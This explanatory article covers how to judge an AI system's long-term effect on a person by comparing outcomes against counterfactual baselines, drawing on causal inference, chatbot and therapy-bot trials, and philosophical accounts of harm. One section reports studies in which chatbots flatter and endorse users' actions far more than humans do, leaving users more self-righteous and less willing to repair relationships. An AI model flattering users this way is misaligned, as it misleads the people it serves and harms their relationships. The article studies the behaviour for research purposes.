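# Counterfactual baselines for judging an AI's cumulative influence on a person

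## Why does judging an AI's influence on a person need a comparison?

A counterfactual baseline is what would have happened to a person if a particular thing had been absent or different. We compare it with the person's actual life to judge what difference that thing made. Here the thing is an AI system that the person uses over months or years, such as a tutor, an assistant or a companion chatbot. The outcome may be a test score, a level of loneliness, a skill, or some broader measure of how the person is developing.

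Suppose a student scores 60 on a mathematics test, studies for a year with an AI tutor, and then scores 66. Similar students without the tutor also start the year at 60 but finish it at 70. If they are a fair guide to how she would have done on her own, the tutor's effect on her score is 66 − 70 = −4. This is consistent with her gain of 6 points, which compares her only with her earlier self. Conversely, a widower who grows lonelier over a winter of talking to a chatbot has still benefited from it if he would have grown even lonelier without it.

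### Two outcomes, one of them missing

An AI's effect on a person is the difference between the outcome that person would have with the AI, Y(1), and the outcome they would have without it over the same period, Y(0). Statisticians call these potential outcomes and write the effect as Y(1) − Y(0). They usually trace this framework to Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, though the philosopher David Lewis had formalized counterfactuals a year earlier. As *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Lewis's account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds.

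The student's Y(1) is 66, which her teacher can read off the test. Nobody ever sees her Y(0), so the figure of 70 comes from other people. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". No one can observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so no one can observe the effect on that person. In one of Holland's examples, which is close to the tutor case, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one and then takes a test. Her score under the other program stays unknown.

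Holland describes a person flicking a light switch who feels sure of knowing what the room is like with the switch on and with it off. That confidence depends on assuming that the room would have stayed dark if nobody had touched the switch. If the light has been going on and off by itself all evening, the person loses that confidence. Every causal claim needs an assumption like this to fill in the missing outcome, and observation alone usually cannot confirm it. Such assumptions are much more believable for light switches than for people.

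### Why the obvious comparisons fail

The easiest way to fill in the missing outcome is to use the person's own past. A before-and-after comparison treats the student's earlier score of 60 as her Y(0), which assumes that she would otherwise have learned nothing all year. But children learn anyway, moods change with the seasons, and people who start using a companion app in an unusually bad month will often feel better the next month whatever they do. Holland gives two requirements for measuring the same unit twice. The response must not depend on when it is measured, and neither the first treatment nor its measurement may affect the second result. Many physical devices meet both requirements, but a growing child meets neither.

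Comparing users with non-users avoids the problem of time and runs into another. People choose whether to use an AI, and those who choose it may already differ from those who do not. The resulting false appearance of an effect is called confounding. Some invented numbers show how large it can be. Suppose that a chatbot lowers everyone's loneliness by 2 points on a 100-point scale. The people who take it up would have scored 50 without it, and the people who leave it alone score 40. A survey then finds users at 48 and non-users at 40, and the chatbot, which helped every one of its users, appears to have made them 8 points lonelier. Holland gives the arithmetic in general form. When the effect is the same for everyone,

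observed difference = true effect + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0)),

or here 8 = −2 + 10. The term in brackets contains the users' average outcome without the chatbot, which is exactly what no survey can record.

There is evidence that chatbot users differ in this way. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. Those who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more. Chatbot use did not significantly predict changes in that broad measure of connection, but increased use did predict increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. A survey taken at one moment would not distinguish loneliness that preceded chatbot use from loneliness that followed it.

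### What random assignment recovers, and what it leaves out

Random assignment deals with the term in brackets. If a coin toss decides who gets the AI, nothing about a person, such as loneliness or ambition, can influence which group they join. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance, but these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The average outcome in the group without the AI then estimates what the other group would have averaged without it, so the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average effect, which is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the trial.

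A trial's estimate of an AI's effect always depends on the alternative used for comparison. As Holland puts it, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause." A trial that compares an AI tutor with a human tutor measures a different effect from one that compares it with no tutor, and both estimates may be correct.

An average can also hide how the AI affected individuals. Imagine a trial in which half the students without the AI score 60 and half score 70, and the scores of students with the AI are split the same way. The average effect is zero. The AI may have changed nobody's score, or it may have added 10 points for every student who would have scored 60 and taken 10 points from every student who would have scored 70. The results would look identical in both cases, because we see each student's score only with the AI or only without it. Holland warns that where effects vary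 widely, the average may be irrelevant to the person being judged, however carefully it was estimated.

Researchers can learn something about how an effect varies by estimating its average within subgroups, such as weaker and stronger students. If the averages differ, the effect is not the same for everyone. Similar averages make a uniform effect more plausible, though students within each subgroup may still respond in opposite ways. Shmueli and colleagues explain that causal studies use group averages because the ideal measure, the effect on each individual, cannot be obtained.

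Two conventions for reporting trials need explaining, since most of the evidence on AI comes in these terms.

The first is the unit of measurement. Tests and questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores, which measures how far scores typically fall from the average. If the SD on the student's test is 10 points, a deficit of 4 points is −0.4 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 34th percentile. If the SD is 20, the same 4 points are −0.2 SD, and the student drops only to about the 42nd. Using SDs makes studies easier to compare, but the result depends on who took part. When students are very similar, the SD is small, so a small change in points becomes a large effect in SDs. Effects of the same size in SDs may also differ in importance, since there is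 no reason to think that 0.2 SD of loneliness matters as much to a person as 0.2 SD of algebra.

The second convention is to compare the groups as the researchers assigned them, whether or not people complied. The difference between the groups is called the intention-to-treat effect. Suppose researchers offer a tutor to 100 students chosen at random, only 40 open it, and those 40 each gain 5 points from it. The average for all 100 rises by 2 points. The average includes the 60 students who never used the tutor because the 40 who did may be keener, and comparing only those 40 with everybody else would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed. The 2-point figure is also useful in practice, since a school can usually offer a tutor more easily than it can make students use one. If the offer itself did nothing for the students who ignored it, and nobody in the other group got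 hold of the tutor, dividing 2 by 0.4 gives the 5-point effect on the students who used it.

### What "cumulative" adds

Cumulative influence is harder to measure than the effect of a single treatment, because it can change over time. Students with an AI tutor might be 2 points ahead of similar students without one after a month, level with them at six months, and 4 points behind at the end of the year because they have practiced less by themselves. A trial that stopped after a month would correctly report a benefit but miss the later decline. Effects can also fade or keep growing after use stops. 404 Media describes a similar contrast with AI companions, where one-off chats lift people's mood but repeated use may not.

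Early effects also change what people do next. A student who relies on the tutor in October may be unable to follow the lessons in November, and rely on it more. If a chatbot cheers someone up, they may start going out again and stop using it, while someone who has become lonelier may use it every night. Loneliness is both a result of past use and a cause of future use. This is called time-varying confounding, and the usual statistical adjustments handle it badly.

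Judging an AI's influence on a person means comparing two histories. If a person can either use or not use an AI in each of twelve months, there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible patterns of use over the year, each with its own potential outcome. The person lives through only one of them. "The effect of AI use" has a definite meaning only once someone specifies which two patterns to compare and when to measure the outcome.

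### An example: four weeks with ChatGPT

A well-known trial of chatbots and loneliness includes nearly all of these comparisons. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a way of communicating with the chatbot (text or one of two voice modes) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

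The trial therefore gives good evidence on whether voice affects people differently from text, or personal conversation differently from impersonal conversation. The revised abstract of October 2025 reports no significant effects of these assigned conditions. Mode and topic could still make a small difference, which the trial could easily miss because its 981 people were spread over nine combinations, with only about 109 in each. The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot at all affects loneliness, because everyone in it had one. If all the versions made people equally lonelier, or equally less lonely, the groups would still have had similar results.

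The participants became less lonely on average over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell how much their loneliness would have changed without ChatGPT. The authors say that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

Most of the public attention went to a different finding, that people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Fortune (2025) began its report, "ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier." But participants chose how long to talk, so the randomization mentioned in the paper's subtitle did not apply to time spent. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonelier people may have talked for longer, or both. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang said the team was wary of anyone concluding that more use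 of the chatbot necessarily does harm.

A later, much larger trial included the comparison group that this one lacked. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults, half of whom held personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as normal. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations but reported that their loneliness rose. Even this trial compares chatbot use with only one alternative, an ordinary month in France, including whatever company, television and software people already had.

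## Compared with what: no AI, another person or a different AI?

The French trial might have reached the opposite conclusion if it had compared chatbot use with a month of phone calls to friends, or with a month of using a differently designed chatbot. People judge an AI's influence against seven main baselines, each suited to a different question.

- The person's earlier state: has she changed since she started using the AI?
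- No AI: how would she be doing if she had no access to AI of any kind?
- Business as usual: what does this AI add to the things people ordinarily do, including their use of other software and other AI?
- The displaced activity: did the AI serve her better than whatever it took the place of?
- A human helper: would a person have done more for her? The answer depends on whether we mean someone she could really have had or an ideal helper.
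- Another version of the AI: would a different design have been better for her?
- What she was owed: did the AI meet a standard, such as a professional duty or a promise? Nobody can estimate this baseline from data alone, because someone has to argue for the standard.

Suppose a woman moves abroad, talks to a companion chatbot for a year, and then scores 60 on a 100-point scale of how connected she feels to other people. The table compares her score with invented scores for each baseline.

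| Baseline | What it means for her | Score | Difference | The chatbot looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | The day she installed it | 50 | +10 | a benefit |
| No AI | No companion, and no translation app either | 52 | +8 | a benefit |
| Business as usual | The usual mix of activities and apps among newcomers | 60 | 0 | neither |
| Displaced activity | The choir she would have joined | 66 | −6 | a harm |
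| Available human | A volunteer who phones for ten minutes a week | 57 | +3 | a benefit |
| Ideal human | A wise friend who is free every evening | 80 | −20 | a harm |
| Another version | The same companion, set to encourage her to go out | 64 | −4 | a harm |
| What she was owed | The result the company promised | 65 | −5 | a harm |

Her own score is the same in every row. "No AI" and "displaced activity" give opposite signs because she uses the translation app to talk to her neighbors. With no AI at all, she would have lost those conversations, but if only the companion had been removed, she would have gone to the choir. The two human helpers are 23 points apart, so "worse than a human" means little unless we specify which human. The same problem arises with AI tutors. Anyone applying a formal definition of harm has to pick one row in advance, called the default action.

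### The case for what people would otherwise have done

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), the persuasion researcher Ben Tappin argued that the effect of using a chatbot depends on the alternative it is compared with, which can change the sign of the effect as well as its size. Similarly, a drug can look beneficial against a placebo but useless, or even harmful, against the treatment patients already get. Tappin acknowledges that the point isn't new (Holland made it in 1986), but he argues that people lose sight of it when they turn experiments into headlines and policy. He notes that the EU's AI Act refers to decisions people "would not have otherwise taken" but, as far as he can tell, doesn't specify the alternative.

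One of his examples concerns what people know. In experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety, participants who researched the topic with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who did no research, and did about as well as those who searched the internet. When researchers compared chatbots with material written by scientific experts, the results were mixed, and in some cases the chatbot users knew less.

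Tappin accepts that different goals call for different baselines. But for learning how chatbots affect individuals and society, he thinks the correct baseline is whatever people would have been doing otherwise. When people adopt a chatbot, they give up something else, and the consequence of adopting it is the difference between using the chatbot and doing what it replaced.

This seems right as a definition of impact, but it is hard to apply, partly because the alternative differs from person to person. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day might otherwise have called a close friend or, without close friends, spent the evening brooding. That is a reason to expect isolated people to gain the most, but we shouldn't assume they have nothing to lose. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a study in which intense chatbot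 use was associated with lower well-being among people with smaller social networks. This is only a correlation, and the unhappiest isolated people may simply use chatbots most.

The alternative also changes as AI spreads. Tappin notes that the friend you would have called may be busy with a chatbot of their own. Suppose that in the invented example, half the choir stays home with companion apps and the choir disbands. The woman's alternative drops from 66 to, say, 55, and her chatbot goes from 6 points worse than the alternative to 5 points better, although it has not improved and she is no better off. Each person can then benefit from using a chatbot, given what everyone else is doing, even if all of them would be better off had none of them started. To judge the effect on society, we would have to compare whole communities with more and less AI, which is much harder than comparing individuals.

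A bad alternative also makes it easy for an AI to look good. If the woman would otherwise have spent the year alone, almost any companion might help her, including one that deceived her. Comparison with Tappin's baseline shows that she gained, but not whether the AI should have treated her better.

### An agreeable chatbot against a disapproving one

Tappin's main example is a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models, which were tested between March and August 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven open-weight models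 from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The humans in that comparison were strangers to the people they were judging. For 3,027 general requests for advice, the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, and they endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. Another 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was necessarily 0%. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found similar results using judgments from online crowdworkers, but crowdworkers are strangers too. As Tappin points out, people often take a quarrel to a spouse, a friend or a colleague, who may be more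 flattering than Reddit and perhaps even more flattering than the AI. The researchers didn't collect judgments from people who knew the users, so the study can't settle this.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." People who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who had talked to the other version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments,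 where participants only imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply.

These results are good evidence that an agreeable AI and a disapproving one affect people differently, but they don't show which one changed people's scores. The paper describes the 1.04-point difference as a 25% increase, which puts the two averages at about 4.2 and 5.2. If people who had talked to nobody would have scored 4.2, the agreeable chatbot made its users more self-righteous and the disapproving one had no effect. If they would have scored 5.2, the whole difference comes from the disapproving chatbot lowering its users' scores. The paper acknowledges the lack of a neutral condition, explaining that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. It also suggests that flattery may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice, which is plausible, but testing it would require a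 group that got no advice.

Users are poorly placed to make the comparison themselves. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants were equally likely to rate the agreeable and disapproving versions as objective.

A follow-up added the missing groups. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale, or 0.20 SD. The researchers found no significant difference in how much time the two groups spent with other people. This comparison is again between two chatbots, so the 0.19-point difference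 measures the effect of flattery on people who are already talking to an AI. A company deciding how its chatbot should behave needs that comparison, but someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all would want the comparison with the no-AI group.

### A therapy chatbot against a waiting list

The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot compared it with a waiting list, which probably made the chatbot look better than many other baselines would have. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues describe the trial in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025). They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They compared people who used Therabot, a generative chatbot that experts fine-tuned for mental health treatment, for four weeks with people on a waiting list for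 it. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms more than the waiting list in all three conditions.

Being on a waiting list is different from going untreated. Some research suggests that it can make symptoms worse, and Tappin thinks this is because it is stressful to know that you could be getting help and aren't. People may also put off looking for other help while they wait. In an invented example, symptoms fall by 6 points with the chatbot, by 1 point on a waiting list, by 3 points among people who are left alone and by 8 points with a human therapist. The chatbot would then be 5 points better than a waiting list, 3 points better than being left alone and 2 points worse than a therapist.

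A waiting list is still a realistic alternative for some people. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Many of these patients have no therapist for a chatbot to replace, but they may have medication, a support group, a self-help program or an ordinary chatbot. The trial doesn't compare Therabot with any of these.

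The Therabot trial doesn't compare the software with a therapist either, though the publicity encouraged readers to think of one. Dartmouth announced that participants "likened" Therabot to working with a therapist and trusted it to a comparable degree. This describes how participants felt about the software, and a patient can trust one treatment as much as another that works better.

The waiting list also makes it hard to tell why Therabot worked. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports three explanations from the researchers: Therabot draws on established psychotherapies, people could use it whenever they liked, and generative AI let it hold open-ended, personal conversations. People on the waiting list got none of these, so the result fits any of them. A trial comparing Therabot with an equally available scripted chatbot could test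 whether generative AI matters.

Other researchers have used a more demanding control group. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study whose comparison group could attend mental health events and use counseling. Their teachers were also encouraged to look out for them. The group using Replika, a companion app, was less lonely at one, three and five months. Both groups had something to turn to, so this is closer to a comparison with business as usual.

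### A chatbot against a stranger, YouTube, a journal and nothing

A series of experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Research* compared a companion chatbot with several alternatives. The article's working paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), describes an experiment from April 2023 in which people spent 15 minutes on one of several activities. Some talked to a companion chatbot built on GPT-3, while others talked to an anonymous stranger online, watched YouTube, or sat alone with their thoughts, away from devices, people and pets. Everyone reported their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

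| Activity | People analyzed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Sitting alone | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Subtracting one change from another gives a real version of the invented table above. The chatbot reduced loneliness by almost 12 points compared with sitting alone and by almost 4 points compared with YouTube, and it did about as well as a stranger. The gap between the chatbot and sitting alone is so large partly because sitting alone made people lonelier. Having to sit for 15 minutes without a phone is also an unusual alternative, since most people who are bored and alone can at least pick up a book.

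The smaller gaps are less certain. The fall in loneliness was statistically significant for the chatbot and not for YouTube, but that alone doesn't show that the two falls differ, especially with groups this small. The random assignment was also imperfect. If the software couldn't pair someone with a stranger within a minute, it moved them to a group that talked to a chatbot they were told was human. The researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits, mostly because of a confusing question asked after the activity. They report that the results held when they included these people, though Tappin warns that such exclusions can bias the estimates.

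A second experiment, in April 2024, is more relevant to cumulative influence. For a week, one group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day while another only filled in a daily loneliness survey. Among the 314 people in the chatbot group who finished the week, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. After chatting, they were also less lonely than the 362 people who finished in the survey-only group, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days. However, the gap did not grow significantly over the week. The chatbot seems to have reduced loneliness by a similar amount each day, with no sign that the reductions added up. The researchers describe the benefit in Stanford Social Innovation Review as a reduction in "momentary feelings of loneliness", at least over a day and a week.

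De Freitas and colleagues also compared versions of the AI by giving 1,381 people 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1, while a chatbot that could do only arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar had no significant effect. So the companion's manner accounts for most of its benefit, at least over 15 minutes. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), also tests whether confiding in something or being distracted would be enough. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal did, but a two-week trial described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* found no such advantage.

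None of these experiments included an evening with friends or family. Time with friends may be the alternative that matters most over a year, because it also helps keep the friendships going. Someone who skips one dinner with friends to talk to a chatbot might even report feeling less lonely that night than if they had gone, but if they skip dinner every week, their friends may stop inviting them.

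### Finding out what AI displaces

To apply Tappin's baseline, researchers need to know what people give up and how each of those things would have affected them. If a person's time with an AI would otherwise have gone to several activities, then roughly

effect of the AI = change with the AI − (share₁ × change₁ + share₂ × change₂ + …),

where each share is the fraction of the time that one activity would have taken. Take the changes from the GPT-3 experiment and suppose that 50% of the chatbot time would have gone to YouTube, 30% to sitting alone and 20% to talking with a stranger. The average change without the chatbot would be 0.5 × (−3.1) + 0.3 × 4.9 + 0.2 × (−7.1) = −1.5, so the chatbot's effect would be −6.8 + 1.5 = −5.3 points of loneliness. If all the time would have gone to talking with the stranger, the effect would be +0.3, or practically nothing. The formula assumes that the activities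 affect these people as they affected the people in the experiment, and that their effects simply add up, which is doubtful over a long period.

Little is known about what share of chatbot use replaces each alternative. De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness. Social media and YouTube were the most popular answers, followed by games, films and music, and nobody mentioned an AI companion. That supports using YouTube as a comparison for people who don't use companions, but people who do may have different alternatives. Garofalo and Vecchione (2025), in *All the Lonely People*, asked chatbot users what time of day they used one, and the usual answer was "When I'm alone", often late at night. Chatbot use at those times may not replace much time with friends, but it could well replace sleep.

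Social media researchers have developed several ways to measure displacement, including time-use diaries, in which people record their online and offline activities through the day. But people forget things, and diaries handle overlapping activities badly, such as chatting with an AI while watching television. Counting hours can also be misleading. Someone may spend five minutes asking a chatbot a question instead of asking a parent, and the change would barely show up in a diary, even though asking the parent might have led to a longer talk.

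Digital traces, such as browsing records and social media posts, don't rely on memory. Browsing records have shown, for example, that people click through to websites less often when they see an AI summary. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used social media data to study people who took up companion apps. But digital traces miss most of what happens offline. If someone stops going to the pub, the trace may show only that they are online more.

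Repeated short surveys ask people on their phones, often several times a day, what they are doing and how they feel. These surveys rely less on memory than a diary does, but people may ignore them when they are busy or in company, and those are the moments that matter in a study of displacement. Answering the questions can also affect people. In the week-long chatbot experiment, the group that only filled in surveys became less lonely too, by about 1.4 points a day, and the researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring.

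All three methods record what people did, but displacement concerns what they would have done without the AI. A diary that shows an hour with a chatbot and no phone calls doesn't show whether the person would otherwise have called someone. To estimate that, researchers can randomly assign access to the AI and use these methods in both groups. If people with the chatbot average 20 minutes less television and 10 minutes less sleep than people without it, those 30 minutes are an estimate of what it displaced. Ibrahim and colleagues did a simple version of this when they compared how much time people spent with others. This design measures only average displacement, so a chatbot that keeps some people at home and gives others the confidence to go out could appear to displace nothing.

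## When does doing worse than the baseline count as harm?

The woman who moved abroad ended her year less connected to other people than she would have been with a choir, a better-designed chatbot or a wise friend who was free every evening. We might well say that the chatbot harmed her by keeping her from the choir, but few people would say it harmed her by being worse company than an ideal friend. We can use a baseline to measure a shortfall, but we need an account of what harm is to decide whether the shortfall counts as one.

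Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most common among philosophers, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the account using Lewis's possible-worlds approach to counterfactuals, comparing the person's actual life with her life in the closest world where the event doesn't happen. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a paper by Adam Wingårdh, describes accounts of this kind as still dominant.

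On this view, the AI tutor harmed the student who scored 66 instead of 70, even though her score rose during the year. Harm doesn't require fault. A falling boulder can harm a hiker even if nobody pushed it, so we can ask whether an AI harmed someone without first deciding whether software can have intentions or duties.

The account concerns overall harm rather than harm in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm. If the tutor left the student 4 points below her baseline in mathematics but freed her evenings for friends, it may have harmed her in mathematics and benefited her overall. Most trials measure only one or two outcomes, so they usually provide evidence about harm in one respect.

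### When something else would have done the same damage

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley raised two objections to the counterfactual account that he considered very serious. In the first, which *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also discusses, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call this preemption because one cause acts first and stops another from producing the same result.

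Preemption, in which one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced, is common with software. Suppose a student has a chatbot write her essays for a year and never learns to write. If that chatbot hadn't existed, she would have used a rival, with the same result. The counterfactual account implies that her chatbot didn't harm her. The rival didn't harm her either, since she never used it. If we imagine removing every such chatbot at once, we could conclude that together they harmed her, but we still wouldn't know whether the one she used did.

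One reply is to look at timing. *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming* (Feinberg, 1986) discusses a boy who falls from a cliff toward certain death and, on the way down, touches a wire that an electric company has negligently left live. Feinberg holds that the company harmed him, but that the harm is much less grave because he was worse off for only about a second. Similarly, if the student would have switched to the rival a month later, she lost a month of practice by using her chatbot. Timing doesn't show that she was harmed if she would have used the rival from the first day.

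Another reply holds the other cause fixed. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine that Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Without Alice's theft, Eve would have taken the clubs and Bob would be no better off. Richens and colleagues instead compare his actual situation with one in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve, as in reality, doesn't either. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice directly harmed him. They call this path-specific harm, because it leaves out the effect that Alice's act had through Eve. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict with a definition of causation that lets them keep some facts as they were while changing others. In the essay case, either method lets us compare the student with a version of herself who used neither chatbot, and conclude that the chatbot harmed her.

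But it isn't always right to hold the other cause fixed. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops someone else from taking $2. They also describe a woman who shoots Bob painlessly because his captor is about to torture him to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet intuitively the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. The researchers conclude that direct harm differs from total harm and that people care about one or the other depending on the situation. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves too much freedom to whoever builds the model, who can change the verdict by choosing which causal paths to count.

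That complaint is fair, though the purpose of the inquiry often limits the choice of baseline. A regulator deciding whether to ban one chatbot should count the students who would switch to its rival, but someone asking what the chatbot itself did to a student's writing should leave the rival out.

Philosophers haven't agreed on how to repair the account. *The preemption problem* argues that none of the repairs it examines works. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme proposes revising the account to prioritize the alternatives relevant to the question at hand.

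### When an act only fails to help

Bradley's second objection matters more for judging AI. In his example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible: "Merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person." Almost any AI product could be better than it is, and if every missing improvement counted as harming every user, calling a product harmful would mean very little.

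Justin Klocksiem answers this objection in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). As Hanna explains it, whether an act harms someone or only fails to benefit them depends on how close the better outcome was. If the better outcome was already going to happen and someone prevented it, we tend to see a harm. If someone would have had to step in to bring it about, we see only a failure to benefit. On this account, a tutor that talks a student out of a study group she was about to join harms her, while a tutor that never mentions study groups fails to benefit her.

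Hanna thinks this is partly right, but accepts that Batman may have harmed Robin. If Batman would otherwise have gone through with the gift, the Joker harmed Robin by preventing it. The Joker did this only by changing Batman's mind, and the change of mind affected Robin in the same way. So if the Joker harmed Robin, Batman did too, though only slightly. Hanna suggests we are reluctant to accept this conclusion because we tend to call acts harmful when we think they are wrong, and Batman was free to keep his clubs.

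On Hanna's view, not every missed benefit is a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. The closest world in which he doesn't make that decision may be one where the idea never occurs to him. Robin has no Batmobile there either, so the decision wouldn't make him worse off.

Klocksiem has since offered another answer, which distinguishes between there being harm and an agent having done harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this answer in *Doing Harm*.

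### When the baseline is itself bad

A person's alternative to using an AI may be unjust. Suppose a school authority neglects a village, leaving its children without a mathematics teacher, and then installs a poor AI tutor. The children learn a little more than they would have without it. On the counterfactual account, the tutor therefore benefits them, and the benefit looks larger the worse the authority's earlier neglect was.

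Feinberg suggests a change that would deal with this. We could ask how the person would have fared if the agent had "acted as he should have", rather than if the agent hadn't acted. If the authority owed the children a competent teacher, it harmed them by giving them only the tutor. A charity that owed the children nothing would have benefited them by donating the same tutor.

Bradley and Hanna both oppose building morality into the definition of harm. Boulders and earthquakes can harm people even though they have no duties, and a person who justifiably kills an attacker in self-defense harms the attacker without doing anything wrong. A moral baseline also makes some arguments circular. If we have to decide how a company should have acted before we can tell whether it harmed its users, we can't then use that harm to show that the company acted wrongly.

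Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theory should do without it. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* finds that the two leading families of accounts, the counterfactual and the causal, both face apparently fatal counterexamples. The computer scientists who took up the problem in 2022 kept the concept but required anyone who uses it to state the standard of comparison.

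### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues start with a default level of well-being, which they call the default utility. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, he normally hasn't harmed him, because the default is that Robin has none. But if Batman is a professional golfer and Robin is a loyal caddy who has received new clubs every season, the default plausibly includes new clubs, in which case keeping them harms Robin. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

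Under the second condition, an act that achieves the best available result doesn't count as harm. Surgery that brings only temporary relief leaves a patient below the default of full health, but if nothing could have done better, the surgeon hasn't harmed him. Likewise, a chatbot that eases a widower's grief without ending it hasn't harmed him merely because he is still grieving.

The verdict then depends on which alternatives were available. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. The manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to respond to an alert, so instead of alerting its driver, Bob, the car steers into a safety fence and injures him less severely than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues call an act strictly harmful only if the alternative would have turned out no worse. If the only alternative was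 to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about which alternatives were available.

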